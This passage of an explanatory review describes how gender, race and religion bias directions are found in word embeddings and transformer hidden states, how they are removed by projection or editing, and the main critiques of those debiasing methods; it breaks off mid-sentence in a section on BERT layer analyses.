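# Linear gender and demographic bias subspaces in language models, from word embeddings to the residual stream

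## What a bias direction is and how it is found and removed

Language models turn text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and do all their computing on them. Gender, race and other demographic attributes often correspond to particular directions among these vectors. For example, the vectors for texts about women are, on average, shifted in a particular direction from the vectors for similar texts about men. A bias direction is a direction that tracks a difference between two demographic groups or a stereotype about them. One or more bias directions span a bias subspace.

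In the best-known early example, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that a single direction in word embeddings accounted for most of the difference between words such as "she" and "he". Later researchers looked for similar directions inside transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, and asked whether they affect the models' decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients. These directions are of interest partly because simple arithmetic can delete them, so if the bias lies along one, a developer could remove it from a finished model without retraining.

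### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one token as

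h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, and a(l) and f(l) are the contributions of attention and feed-forward. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of transformers in detail, and two of the properties it describes matter for bias. First, whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a gender signal that first appears in layer 5 may still be there in layer 20. Second, the coordinates of the stream have no special status,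 because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect a single "gender coordinate". One has to look for a direction, which will usually mix many coordinates (the stream has hundreds of them in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones).

A static word embedding has no layers and holds one vector per word, whatever the sentence. "Grandfather" gets the same vector as a relative and as the verb in "to grandfather a regulation". A transformer gives the two uses different hidden states. It also computes a new hidden state for each token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model produces 320. Looking for a bias direction in a transformer therefore means choosing a layer and a token, and the choice matters. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's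 hidden state cannot include information from later tokens. In "the nurse said she was tired", any gender information in the hidden state for "nurse" must come from "nurse" itself or from the text before it, not from "she".

### Finding a direction

A direction is a vector g of length 1. The inner product h·g (multiply matching coordinates and add the results) gives the position of a hidden state h along g. If k directions g₁ to gₖ are at right angles to one another, all sums of their multiples form a subspace of dimension k, which is a line when k = 1 and a plane when k = 2.

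The commonest recipe today is the difference of group means. Run the model on many texts about each group, average the hidden states within each group to get m₁ and m₂, and scale the difference to length 1:

g = (m₁ − m₂) / ‖m₁ − m₂‖

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) obtained race and gender directions for hiring decisions in nearly this way. They also divided each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's standard deviation, so that a few coordinates with very large values would not dominate.

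Principal component analysis starts from matched pairs, meaning two inputs that differ only in a demographic cue such as a name or a pronoun. Subtract one vector of each pair from the other to get differences d₁ to dₙ. The first principal component is the unit vector g that makes

(d₁·g)² + (d₂·g)² + … + (dₙ·g)²

as large as possible; the second is the best choice at right angles to the first, and so on. Bolukbasi and colleagues worked this way. The method has a useful by-product, because the share of the total that falls to each component is an estimate of how many dimensions the attribute needs. Some component always comes out on top, even among random vectors, so the share means little without a random comparison, which they included.

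The third method trains a linear probe, a classifier with learned weights w and a learned number b that predicts the first group whenever w·h + b is above zero. The boundary between the two predictions is flat and perpendicular to w, so w/‖w‖ can serve as the direction, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* explains (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

These methods can give different directions from the same data. Suppose two groups differ on average only in the first of two coordinates, and within each group the coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means points along (1, 0). A probe can separate the groups better by subtracting some of the second coordinate, which cancels part of the noise in the first. The best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference of means.

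Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a difference of means and a probe's weights are different kinds of object. The first is a displacement in the space of hidden states, and the second is a rule for taking measurements in that space. If the first coordinate of every hidden state is multiplied by ten, that coordinate of the difference of means also grows tenfold, but the probe's weight there must shrink to a tenth to give the same output. Principal component analysis also assumes a way of measuring length, because it ranks directions by variance. So two studies that report different "gender directions" for the same model may both be right.

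### Removing a direction, or pushing along it

Projecting out subtracts a vector's component along g:

h′ = h − (h·g)g

If h = (2, 1, 3) and g = (0.6, 0.8, 0), their inner product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Subtracting 2g = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose inner product with g is zero. Removing a whole subspace means subtracting the component along each of its k directions. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) write this as multiplication by the matrix P = I − WᵀW, where the rows of W are the k directions. They advise using the smallest k that works, to limit damage to the other information in the vector.

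Midpoint editing (the literature calls it affine concept editing) sets the component to a value halfway between the two groups:

h′ = h − (h·g − c)g, with c = (m₁·g + m₂·g) / 2

If the group means project to 2 and 4, then c is 3 and the same h becomes (2.6, 1.8, 3).

Either edit gives every hidden state the same value along g, so the groups no longer differ there, but the two edits set different values. Zero has no particular meaning for the model, and in this example it lies well outside the range between the two groups, so zeroing gives later layers vectors of a kind that rarely occurred in training. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing the race and gender directions worked in two openly available models, Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but left the newer Gemma-3 models unable to produce valid answers. They suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations were the cause, and used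 midpoint editing instead.

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αg

With α = −2, the example vector becomes (0.8, −0.6, 3), the same result as projecting out gave, but only because its component was 2. The group means move from 2 and 4 to 0 and 2, so the gap between them is unchanged. Steering is therefore a poor way to equalise two groups at the layer where one applies it, but it works well for testing whether a direction has any influence. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction reversed the sentiment of the text a model generated.

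### Encoded is not the same as used

If a probe can predict gender from hidden states with high accuracy, the hidden states encode that information. Whether the model uses the information to choose its output and whether removing the direction changes the output are separate questions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that work on linear representations often conflates encoding with use.

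A probe can detect information that a model does not use. The clearest demonstration is *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which studied linguistic properties rather than gender in BERT, a Google model that predicts words from their context. A probe on BERT's last layer could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing the 36 directions that held this information barely changed the accuracy of BERT's word predictions (94.2%, compared with 94.0% before), so the model was not using it, at least at that layer. Removing part of speech (noun, verb and so on), which a probe read with 92% accuracy, cut correct predictions from 94% to 62%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much the model relied on a property.

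Deleting almost anything from a hidden state can do harm, so a change in output after an attribute is removed doesn't prove that the model used that attribute. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) showed why this control matters in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, which repeated the test for fine-grained parts of speech. The original method, which trains and projects out one probe after another, needed 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 15%, but 765 random projections lowered it to 5%, so the fall is no evidence that BERT relied on parts of speech. When they removed only 45 directions, one for each tag's mean, accuracy fell to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%, which is evidence that BERT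 did use parts of speech.

A null result can also be misleading. A model that relies on gender may still give the same answer after the edit if information about gender survives in a non-linear form, or in the hidden states of other tokens, from which attention can copy it back at a later layer.

### Which gender, and which bias score

Much of the gender information in a language model is correct. *GKnow* (2026) separates factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning, from gender that a model assigns based on a stereotype. For example, "she" is the right pronoun after "my sister said that", but a strong preference for "she" after "the nurse said that" is a stereotype. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) argues that models should keep factual gender. A chatbot, in its example, should keep using a user's pronouns once the user has revealed them.

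In a static embedding, it is fairly easy to remove gender only from words that should be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the gender direction out of those words and left words like "sister" gendered. A projection in the residual stream usually applies to every token, including both "sister" and "nurse", so if factual and stereotyped gender share a direction, it removes both. This is a real concern because *GKnow* found the two severely entangled, down to individual neurons.

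There are also two kinds of bias score. A representation measure uses vectors inside the model, such as the average size of occupation words' components along the gender direction g. A behavioural measure uses the model's outputs. For example, suppose a model reviews 100 résumés under names typical of one group, then the same 100 under names typical of another. If it recommends 60 interviews the first time and 52 the second, the gap is 8 percentage points. Projecting out g makes the representation measure zero by construction, even if the interview gap remains, so a debiasing result based only on the representation measure is close to circular.

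### Why anyone expected a line

The expectation that a network stores gender along a direction is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. A network could in principle store gender in a nonlinear form instead. The hypothesis owes a lot to the finding that, in some embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The design of transformers gives it some further support, since each layer takes its input from the residual stream through linear maps, which can easily pick out a feature that lies along a line. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction where yes-or-no concepts such as male or female underlie the text, the learned vectors represent those concepts linearly.

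It is less clear how far this carries over to real models. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs cover only the final layer, while experiments tend to find the cleanest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for this. The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, is false because language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, which claims only that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute.

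Results also depend heavily on how the experimenter labels the feature. In a small model of the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate with the labels "black" and "white", but 99% accurate with "mine" and "yours". "Gender" is at least as ambiguous a label. Lee and colleagues note that one study defined it by pairs like "king" and "queen", and another by sentences about nurses.

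To remedy this, they propose tying every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. For demographic bias, this leaves three questions about any model. The first is how linear and low-dimensional the bias is, meaning whether one direction captures it, several are needed, or some of it remains that no linear probe can read. The second is which layers carry it. The third is whether removing the direction changes the biased outputs more than removing a random direction would.

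## The gender direction in word embeddings

Nearly all of this research on static word embeddings dates from 2016 to 2020, when developers used these vectors in search engines, résumé parsers and other language software. Today's chatbots use hidden states instead. The early work still matters because later researchers adopted its method for finding and removing a bias direction, and the main objection to that method also applies to their work.

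Bolukbasi and colleagues used word2vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Their 300-dimensional embedding was trained on Google News articles. They kept 26,377 common words and phrases and scaled each vector to length 1, so that the inner product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. A higher cosine means that the two words occur in more similar contexts.

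### Ten word pairs and one large component

A single pair of words defines gender poorly. The difference between "woman" and "man" contains more than gender, because "man" can also mean humanity and is a verb in "man the station". The team therefore combined ten pairs: three of pronouns (she/he, her/his and herself/himself), one of first names (Mary/John), and six of other words, such as woman/man, daughter/son and gal/guy. As a check, they asked crowd workers to list words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". Sorting the words by whether they were closer to "she" or "he" gave the expected gender for 92% of the first list and 89% of the second. One pair of pronouns captured factual and stereotyped gender about equally well, an early sign of the entanglement that *GKnow* later found inside transformers.

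The first principal component of the ten differences accounted for most of their variance, whereas with ten random vectors the share of variance declined gradually from one component to the next. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, report that in the same embedding the average cosine between two of the ten differences is 0.5, compared with 0.00 for differences between random words. If ten unit vectors all had a cosine of exactly 0.5 with one another, the first component would hold (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55% of the variance and the other nine would hold 5% each. If the ten vectors were perpendicular, each component would hold 10%.

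*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) found a similar result in a re-test on three static embeddings, word2vec, GloVe and FastText. It reports that the first component holds about 48% of the variance among the pairs and the first five hold nearly 80%. One direction therefore dominates, but about half of the variation lies outside it.

These are shares of the variation among gender pairs, which is a tiny part of an embedding's total variation. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) computes a gender dimension by averaging the differences between several word pairs. This dimension accounts for 0.57% of the total variance in the Google News embedding, compared with 0.33% for an average dimension out of 300. Yet words' positions on it had a correlation of 0.88 with survey respondents' ratings of how masculine or feminine the words were.

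A large first component doesn't prove that it represents gender. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) compared matched word pairs with pairs whose members had been shuffled. The matched pairs usually gave a more dominant first component, but in some cases the shuffled ones did.

The direction also depends on the words that define it. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, computed one from the average vectors of ten common female and ten common male first names. Its cosine with the direction from word pairs was 0.809, an angle of 36 degrees. Directions from single pairs are much less stable. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions along each of the ten pair differences separately, and only about a quarter fell on the same side every time. "Surgeon" leaned male along she/he but female along woman/man, and the plural "surgeons" leaned female even along she/he. Pooling ten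 pairs should make the direction somewhat more stable, but a small bias score for an individual word means very little.

### Direct and indirect bias

With g as the first component, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the direct bias of an embedding as the average of

|cos(w, g)|ᶜ

over all words w that ought to be neutral. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap with g counts fully, however slight; at c = 1, a word counts in proportion to its overlap. For 327 occupation words and c = 1 the result was 0.08. That is lower than it may sound, because vectors spread evenly over 300 dimensions would average about 0.05 along any direction at all. The bias is easier to see at the extremes. Along the she/he difference, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". The positions of the occupations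 had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' judgements of how stereotyped each one was.

Direct bias misses associations between two neutral words. In this embedding "receptionist" lay much closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps only because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. To measure such cases, the team split each vector into its component along g and a remainder w⊥, and asked what fraction of the similarity between two words disappears when only the remainders count:

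β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w·v)

Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.3 and each has a component of 0.4 along g. The gender components contribute 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the remainders have an inner product of 0.14. Each remainder has a squared length of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, so rescaling both to unit length gives a similarity of 0.14 / 0.84 = 0.167. The indirect bias is (0.3 − 0.167) / 0.3, or about 44%. The team got 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", and −1% for "pitcher" and "softball", which are related through sport.

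### Neutralise, then equalise

Hard debiasing, the team's main method, needs a list of words that should keep their gender. The team chose 218 such words, including "sister", "king" and "sperm", using dictionary definitions and their own judgement. A linear classifier trained on these extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the full embedding. The team treated the rest as neutral.

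The neutralising step projects g out of every neutral word's vector and rescales the result to length 1. This makes "nurse" neither male nor female along g, but it may still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words also differ in directions other than g.

The equalising step deals with this. For each gendered pair, it averages the two vectors and removes the average's component along g, which leaves a shared part ν. Both words receive ν, and then equal and opposite components along g, just long enough to restore length 1:

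w′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

If g is the first axis and the pair is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.3, 0.8, 0.3), so ν = (0, 0.8, 0.3), and the new vectors are (0.52, 0.8, 0.3) and (−0.52, 0.8, 0.3). A neutral word has zero as its first coordinate, so it now has the same similarity to both. The method centres the pair so that the two words land on opposite sides of zero. In the Google News embedding, "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of g, and without the centring they would have ended up with identical vectors.

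Equalising also removes legitimate differences. Afterwards, "grandmother" shares the sense that "grandfather" has in "to grandfather a regulation". A softer version learns a linear transformation that shrinks the gender components of neutral words while keeping inner products close to their original values, but it removed less of the stereotyping.

Dev and Phillips projected the direction out of every word, without using word lists. They report that this reduced bias more than hard debiasing did. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticises the early projection methods for erasing gender from every token alike, even where it is essential. This criticism fits Dev and Phillips's method, but hard debiasing exempted thousands of words for that reason.

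### What the analogy results are worth

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the method with analogies. A program searched for pairs of similar words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as "she" minus "he", and ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150. A majority of the workers called 19% of the pairs stereotyped before debiasing, including sewing/carpentry and nurse/surgeon, and 6% after hard debiasing. The number of appropriate analogies, such as queen/king, and scores on standard tests of embedding quality stayed about the same. Accuracy on one set of ordinary analogies was 57.0% both before and after.

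The fall from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence than it looks. After the equalising step, the difference between "she" and "he" lies exactly along g. Two neutralised words have no component along g, so neither does their difference, and the program gives the pair a score of zero. Nurse/surgeon therefore could not reappear in the list, whatever else the embedding still contained. The pairs that the workers still called stereotyped, such as hostess/bartender, ballerina/dancer and dictator/strongman, each contain at least one word from the exempt list. In the terms used earlier, this is a representation measure that the edit forces towards zero, and the human raters judge only the pairs that the program outputs.

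The single-answer analogies have a different problem, which Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational*: the standard code cannot return any word in the question. Given "he is to doctor as she is to", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the debiased one returned "physician", but neither could have returned "doctor". Bolukbasi and colleagues mention this restriction in an appendix. When Nissim's group removed it, the original embedding returned "doctor". It also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "computer programmer".

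Zhang and colleagues explain that "man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so subtracting one and adding the other barely moves a vector, and the answer is usually a close neighbour of the starting word. For example, "man is to apple as woman is to" gives "apples". "Homemaker" is fairly close to "computer programmer", with a cosine of 0.50 against an average of 0.13 for random words. They attribute the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" to that similarity, which they suspect is noise. This seems to go a little too far, because "homemaker" still had to score higher than the other neighbours of "computer programmer", and it is the occupation furthest towards "she" in the embedding. But the analogy is a poor measure of how much bias there is.

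### Stereotyped words keep their neighbours

The most damaging criticism came from Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They accepted that hard debiasing completely removes the gender direction from neutral words, and asked whether the stereotypes could still be found in the rest of the embedding. They took the debiased Google News vectors, excluded words that are gendered by definition, and labelled each remaining word male or female by its position along the "he" minus "she" direction in the original embedding.

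In one experiment, they split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by distance without using labels. The clusters matched the gender labels for 99.9% of words before debiasing and 92.5% after. In another, they trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Accuracy was 98.25% before debiasing and 88.88% after, where guessing would give 50%.

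They also counted the male-labelled words among the 100 nearest neighbours of each profession. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias was 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 after. After debiasing, "nurse" is no nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

The geometry behind this is simple. The similarity of two words splits into a part along g and a part from the remainders:

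w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥

If "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a component of 0.3 along g and a similarity of 0.6 (invented numbers), the gender direction contributes only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of that similarity. Projecting it out and rescaling leaves (0.6 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.56. Both words then have no component along g but are still close neighbours. For two occupations with the average overlap of 0.08 with g, the direction contributes less than 0.01, so removing it barely changes their similarity.

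Female-labelled and male-labelled words differ on average along g, but also in subject matter. The most female words in the experiment included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". Projecting out g removes only the part of the difference that lies along g.

The experiments can't distinguish gender bias from topic in what remains after g is removed, so an algorithm that separates clothing from sport may not have found gender bias. But the distinction hardly matters for the uses that worried Gonen and Goldberg. Their example is a résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions. It could learn to mark down stereotypically female words, and would then treat women worse even without access to gender itself. Removing g would do little to prevent this.

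The problem extended beyond hard debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg ran the same tests on a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate so that users could drop it. The classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy, compared with 98.65% for ordinary GloVe.

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) gives a theoretical defence of projection. It proves that, for word2vec, GloVe and similar methods, projection can have the same effect as retraining on text with no bias relative to the words that define the subspace. The proof holds only under certain conditions and covers only bias relative to those defining words, which limits how far it answers Gonen and Goldberg's criticism. In a corpus, "he" and "she" could appear equally often around "nurse" while "nurse" still appears in much the same contexts as "receptionist".

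### A test for curvature

One possible reason so much bias survived the removal of a single direction is that the bias is not linear. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, pointed out that Bolukbasi and colleagues had assumed, without testing it, that gender bias forms a linear subspace. They called this assumption the linear subspace hypothesis and tested it by building a version of the method that could also remove nonlinear structure.

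They replaced principal component analysis with its kernel version. A kernel is a function κ(w, v) that equals the inner product of two vectors after some fixed, usually non-linear map into a larger space. In two dimensions, for example, (w·v)² is the inner product after the map that sends (x, y) to (x², √2·xy, y²). A flat subspace of the larger space can correspond to a curved surface in the original one, and the kernel makes it possible to compute with that subspace without ever writing out the map. The method finds the principal components of the gender pairs in the larger space and corrects the similarity of any two words to

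κ(w, v) − [β₁(w)β₁(v) + … + βₖ(w)βₖ(v)]

where βᵢ(w) is the position of w on component i after the map. If κ is the plain inner product, this is the same as projecting out the ordinary components.

Vargas and Cotterell neutralised all words, skipped the equalising step, and tried several kernels. They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and with Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour correlation and classifier. WEAT takes two sets of words, here about careers and family, and compares how much closer each set is to male names than to female names. A score of zero means there is no difference between the two sets.

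| Measure and embedding | Original | Linear removal | RBF kernel | Sigmoid kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career and family, word2vec | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| WEAT, career and family, GloVe | 1.75 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.44 |
| Neighbour correlation, word2vec | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.708 |
| Neighbour correlation, GloVe | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
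| Classifier accuracy, word2vec | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Classifier accuracy, GloVe | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 91.4% |

The RBF and sigmoid kernels did almost exactly as well as the linear method, and the Laplace kernel was usually worse. There were exceptions, such as a WEAT comparison of mathematics with the arts in word2vec, where the Laplace kernel brought the result closer to zero than linear removal did, but no kernel was consistently better than the linear method. Polynomial kernels up to the fourth degree gave similar WEAT results. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace is suitable for representing gender bias, but allowed that another non-linear method might do better.

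Their result supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis as they state it. Every component that the kernel method can remove is a combination of the mapped vectors of the defining words, "he", "she" and so on. The test therefore shows that, starting from those words, curved removal finds nothing useful that linear removal misses. It doesn't show that the linear subspace holds all the bias, and the table suggests otherwise, since even after linear removal the career and family score stayed well above 1 and the classifier well above chance. (Its 70.2% on word2vec is much lower than Gonen and Goldberg's 88.88%. The two teams debiased the vectors differently, and Vargas and Cotterell do not discuss the gap.)

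Gonen and Goldberg's clustering result suggests that much of the gender information left after debiasing is also linear. K-means with two clusters assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat. This boundary still separated 92.5% of their 1,000 words by stereotype, and the line perpendicular to it is a direction that the debiasing missed.

Taking more components from the same gender pairs does not seem to find the directions that hold the remaining stereotypes, apparently because the differences between "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother" do not vary much along them. Kresin and colleagues removed increasing numbers of components. Direct bias fell to nearly zero after the first, almost by construction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, while the words' nearest neighbours changed more and more. *Is She Even Relevant?*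 (2026) reports a 2020 finding that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions, but such counts come from searches with trained classifiers, a method that belongs to the later work on biographies.

### Race and religion

Bolukbasi and colleagues had already tried a racial direction, from "minorities" to "whites", but left removing it to future work. The occupations nearest the "whites" end included "parliamentarian" and "lawyer", and those nearest the "minorities" end included "butler" and "footballer". In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended hard debiasing to three racial groups (Black, white and Asian) and three religious ones (Christian, Jewish and Muslim). They trained their word2vec vectors on 56 million sentences by American Reddit users.

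They change the method only slightly. Each defining set now has three words instead of two, one per group. They subtract each set's average from its words, pool the results from all sets, and take the first k principal components as the bias subspace. Neutralising and equalising work as before.

Two points always lie on a line, but three generally need a plane, so there is no reason to expect a single direction to be enough for three groups. If groups A, B and C sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, projecting out the direction from A to B makes A and B coincide but leaves C 0.87 away from both. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. The two ends of the gender direction correspond to extreme male and female words, but a component shared by three groups does not have a separate end for each group.

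They measured success by the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between group-related words, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and attributes that should not go with them, such as "violent". A value of 1 means no association. Hard debiasing raised the average from 0.892 to 0.925 for race, from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion, and from 0.623 to 0.700 for gender. All three changes were statistically significant, though the one for race only narrowly (p = 0.03). But this score averages over the groups instead of comparing them. It would indicate bias even if "church", "synagogue" and "mosque" were all equally close to "violent", and it could improve while one group remained worse off than the others.

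The paper's analogies deserve even less weight. Nissim and colleagues found that the one in its title came from a query entered the wrong way round, and that the embedding had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". A later version of the paper dropped the title analogy from the results and reported others, including one that links "muslim" to "warzone". When Nissim's group reran the query for that one on the same embeddings, "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average among the answers.

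In a more informative test, reported in the appendix, Manzini and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour count for religion with subspaces of different sizes. For each religious group, they computed the correlation between a profession's original bias towards the group and the number of its neighbours that shared the bias. Removing one direction lowered the correlation from 0.925 to 0.835 for "christian" and from 0.858 to 0.774 for "muslim", but raised it from 0.767 to 0.795 for "jew". Removing two directions brought all three correlations below their original values, to 0.825, 0.715 and 0.718 respectively. Removing a third made almost no difference.

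## Gender directions in BERT, layer by layer

Google introduced BERT in 2018. Unlike a static embedding, it gives a word a different vector in each sentence and at each layer. It also uses the text on both sides of a word, so in "the nurse said she was tired", its hidden state for "nurse" can include information from "she". The gender direction might therefore change from layer to layer, and the vector for a gender-neutral word might encode gender from the surrounding words.

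Most researchers used the smaller standard version of BERT, which has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. Today's chatbots are far larger, and BERT's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods. Later experiments have confirmed some of the early findings and revised others.

### Two gender components in ELMo

Before BERT became standard, many systems took their word vectors from ELMo, a contextual model built from recurrent networks instead of attention. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) took 400 sentences containing a gendered word and made a gender-swapped copy of each. They then subtracted ELMo's vectors for the occupation words in one version from those in the other. For example, one pair could be "the developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake"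 and the same sentence with "he". The word "secretary" is the same in both, so any difference between its two vectors comes from the pronoun.

These differences had two large principal components, whereas static GloVe vectors had only one. In a plot of a few occupations, the first component separated sentences with "he" from sentences with "she". The second separated words like "lawyer" and "developer" from words like "cashier" and "nurse". The team called the two components contextual and occupational gender.

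If that reading is right, factual and stereotyped gender lie along separate directions, and one could remove the stereotype alone. But the second label rests on only a few plotted words. It is also a little puzzling, because a stereotype attached to "nurse" itself should be much the same in both versions of a sentence and largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. *GKnow* later found the two kinds of gender entangled, which also counts against separate directions.

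*Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that ELMo has less direct bias along its gender direction than static embeddings do. But Zhao and colleagues found that a program for working out which person a pronoun refers to was no fairer with ELMo than a similar program that used only GloVe. The ELMo program scored 79.1 when the pronoun matched the occupation's stereotype and 49.5 when it did not, a gap of 29.6 points, compared with 26.6 for the GloVe program.

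### Removing gender from the input

Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, tested whether projection changes what a system concludes from a sentence. They used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "the woman ate a bagel", so the right answer is "neutral". They generated over two million such pairs, and models built on ELMo and BERT answered "neutral" for only 39% and 40% of them, respectively.

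ELMo has three layers, and the team easily found a dominant gender direction in each. Removing it from all three raised the share of neutral answers to 41.9%, only slightly more than the 41.2% reached by removing random directions. Removing it only from the bottom layer, which is a static word vector, worked much better, raising the share to 50.2%, compared with 40.2% for random directions. Finding a clear gender direction in a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that removing it there will help.

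In BERT, the team removed the difference between "he" and "she" from the input vectors, before the first layer. Doing this only at test time slightly lowered the share of neutral answers, from 39.7% to 37.1%. Doing it during fine-tuning as well, the further training that adapts BERT to a task, raised the share to 52.6%. Removing random directions in the same way lowered it to 29.6%. The gender direction therefore mattered, but removing it helped only when the later layers learned the task without it, and nearly half the answers were still wrong. For nationality and religion, the same edit to ELMo's bottom layer made the answers less neutral.

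### One direction for each layer

Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, looked for gender directions at every layer. They wrote two sentences that were identical except for 11 gendered word pairs, nine of them from the ten that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, plus queen/king and aunt/uncle. They put this many gendered words in each sentence to make the context unambiguous. They ran both sentences through BERT, subtracted the hidden states position by position, and computed the principal components of the differences separately for the embedding layer (layer 0) and each of the 12 transformer layers. At layer 0, only the vectors for the gendered words can differ between the sentences. From layer 1 on, the vectors for the neutral words can differ too, because attention adds information from the gendered words.

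One way to check what a component represents is to measure its gender separability, which is how accurately a cut-off along the component separates male from female words. The cut-off is chosen to best separate the projected vectors of the words in 222 training pairs, then tested on 595 other male words and 404 other female words, where always guessing "male" would score 60%. The first component had high separability at every layer. In the middle layers, the second component did about as well.

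Bhardwaj and colleagues then compared each layer's components with the first component at layer 0. The first component stayed similar across all layers, which suggests that much of the gender information enters with the word vectors and passes up through the layers. The second component also became more similar to the layer 0 component in the middle layers. They concluded that the second component adds little and that one direction per layer is enough.

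This conclusion doesn't follow. The components of a layer are at right angles, so the squares of their cosines with any fixed direction add up to at most 1. As an invented example, suppose the layer-0 direction has a cosine of 0.7 with each of the two components at layer 6. It then lies almost entirely in the plane they span, since 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, and projecting out the first component removes only about half of its squared length. Two perpendicular components that both separate male from female words are better evidence for a two-dimensional gender subspace in the middle layers than for a one-dimensional one.

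Their removal method partly gets around this problem by working upwards from the input:

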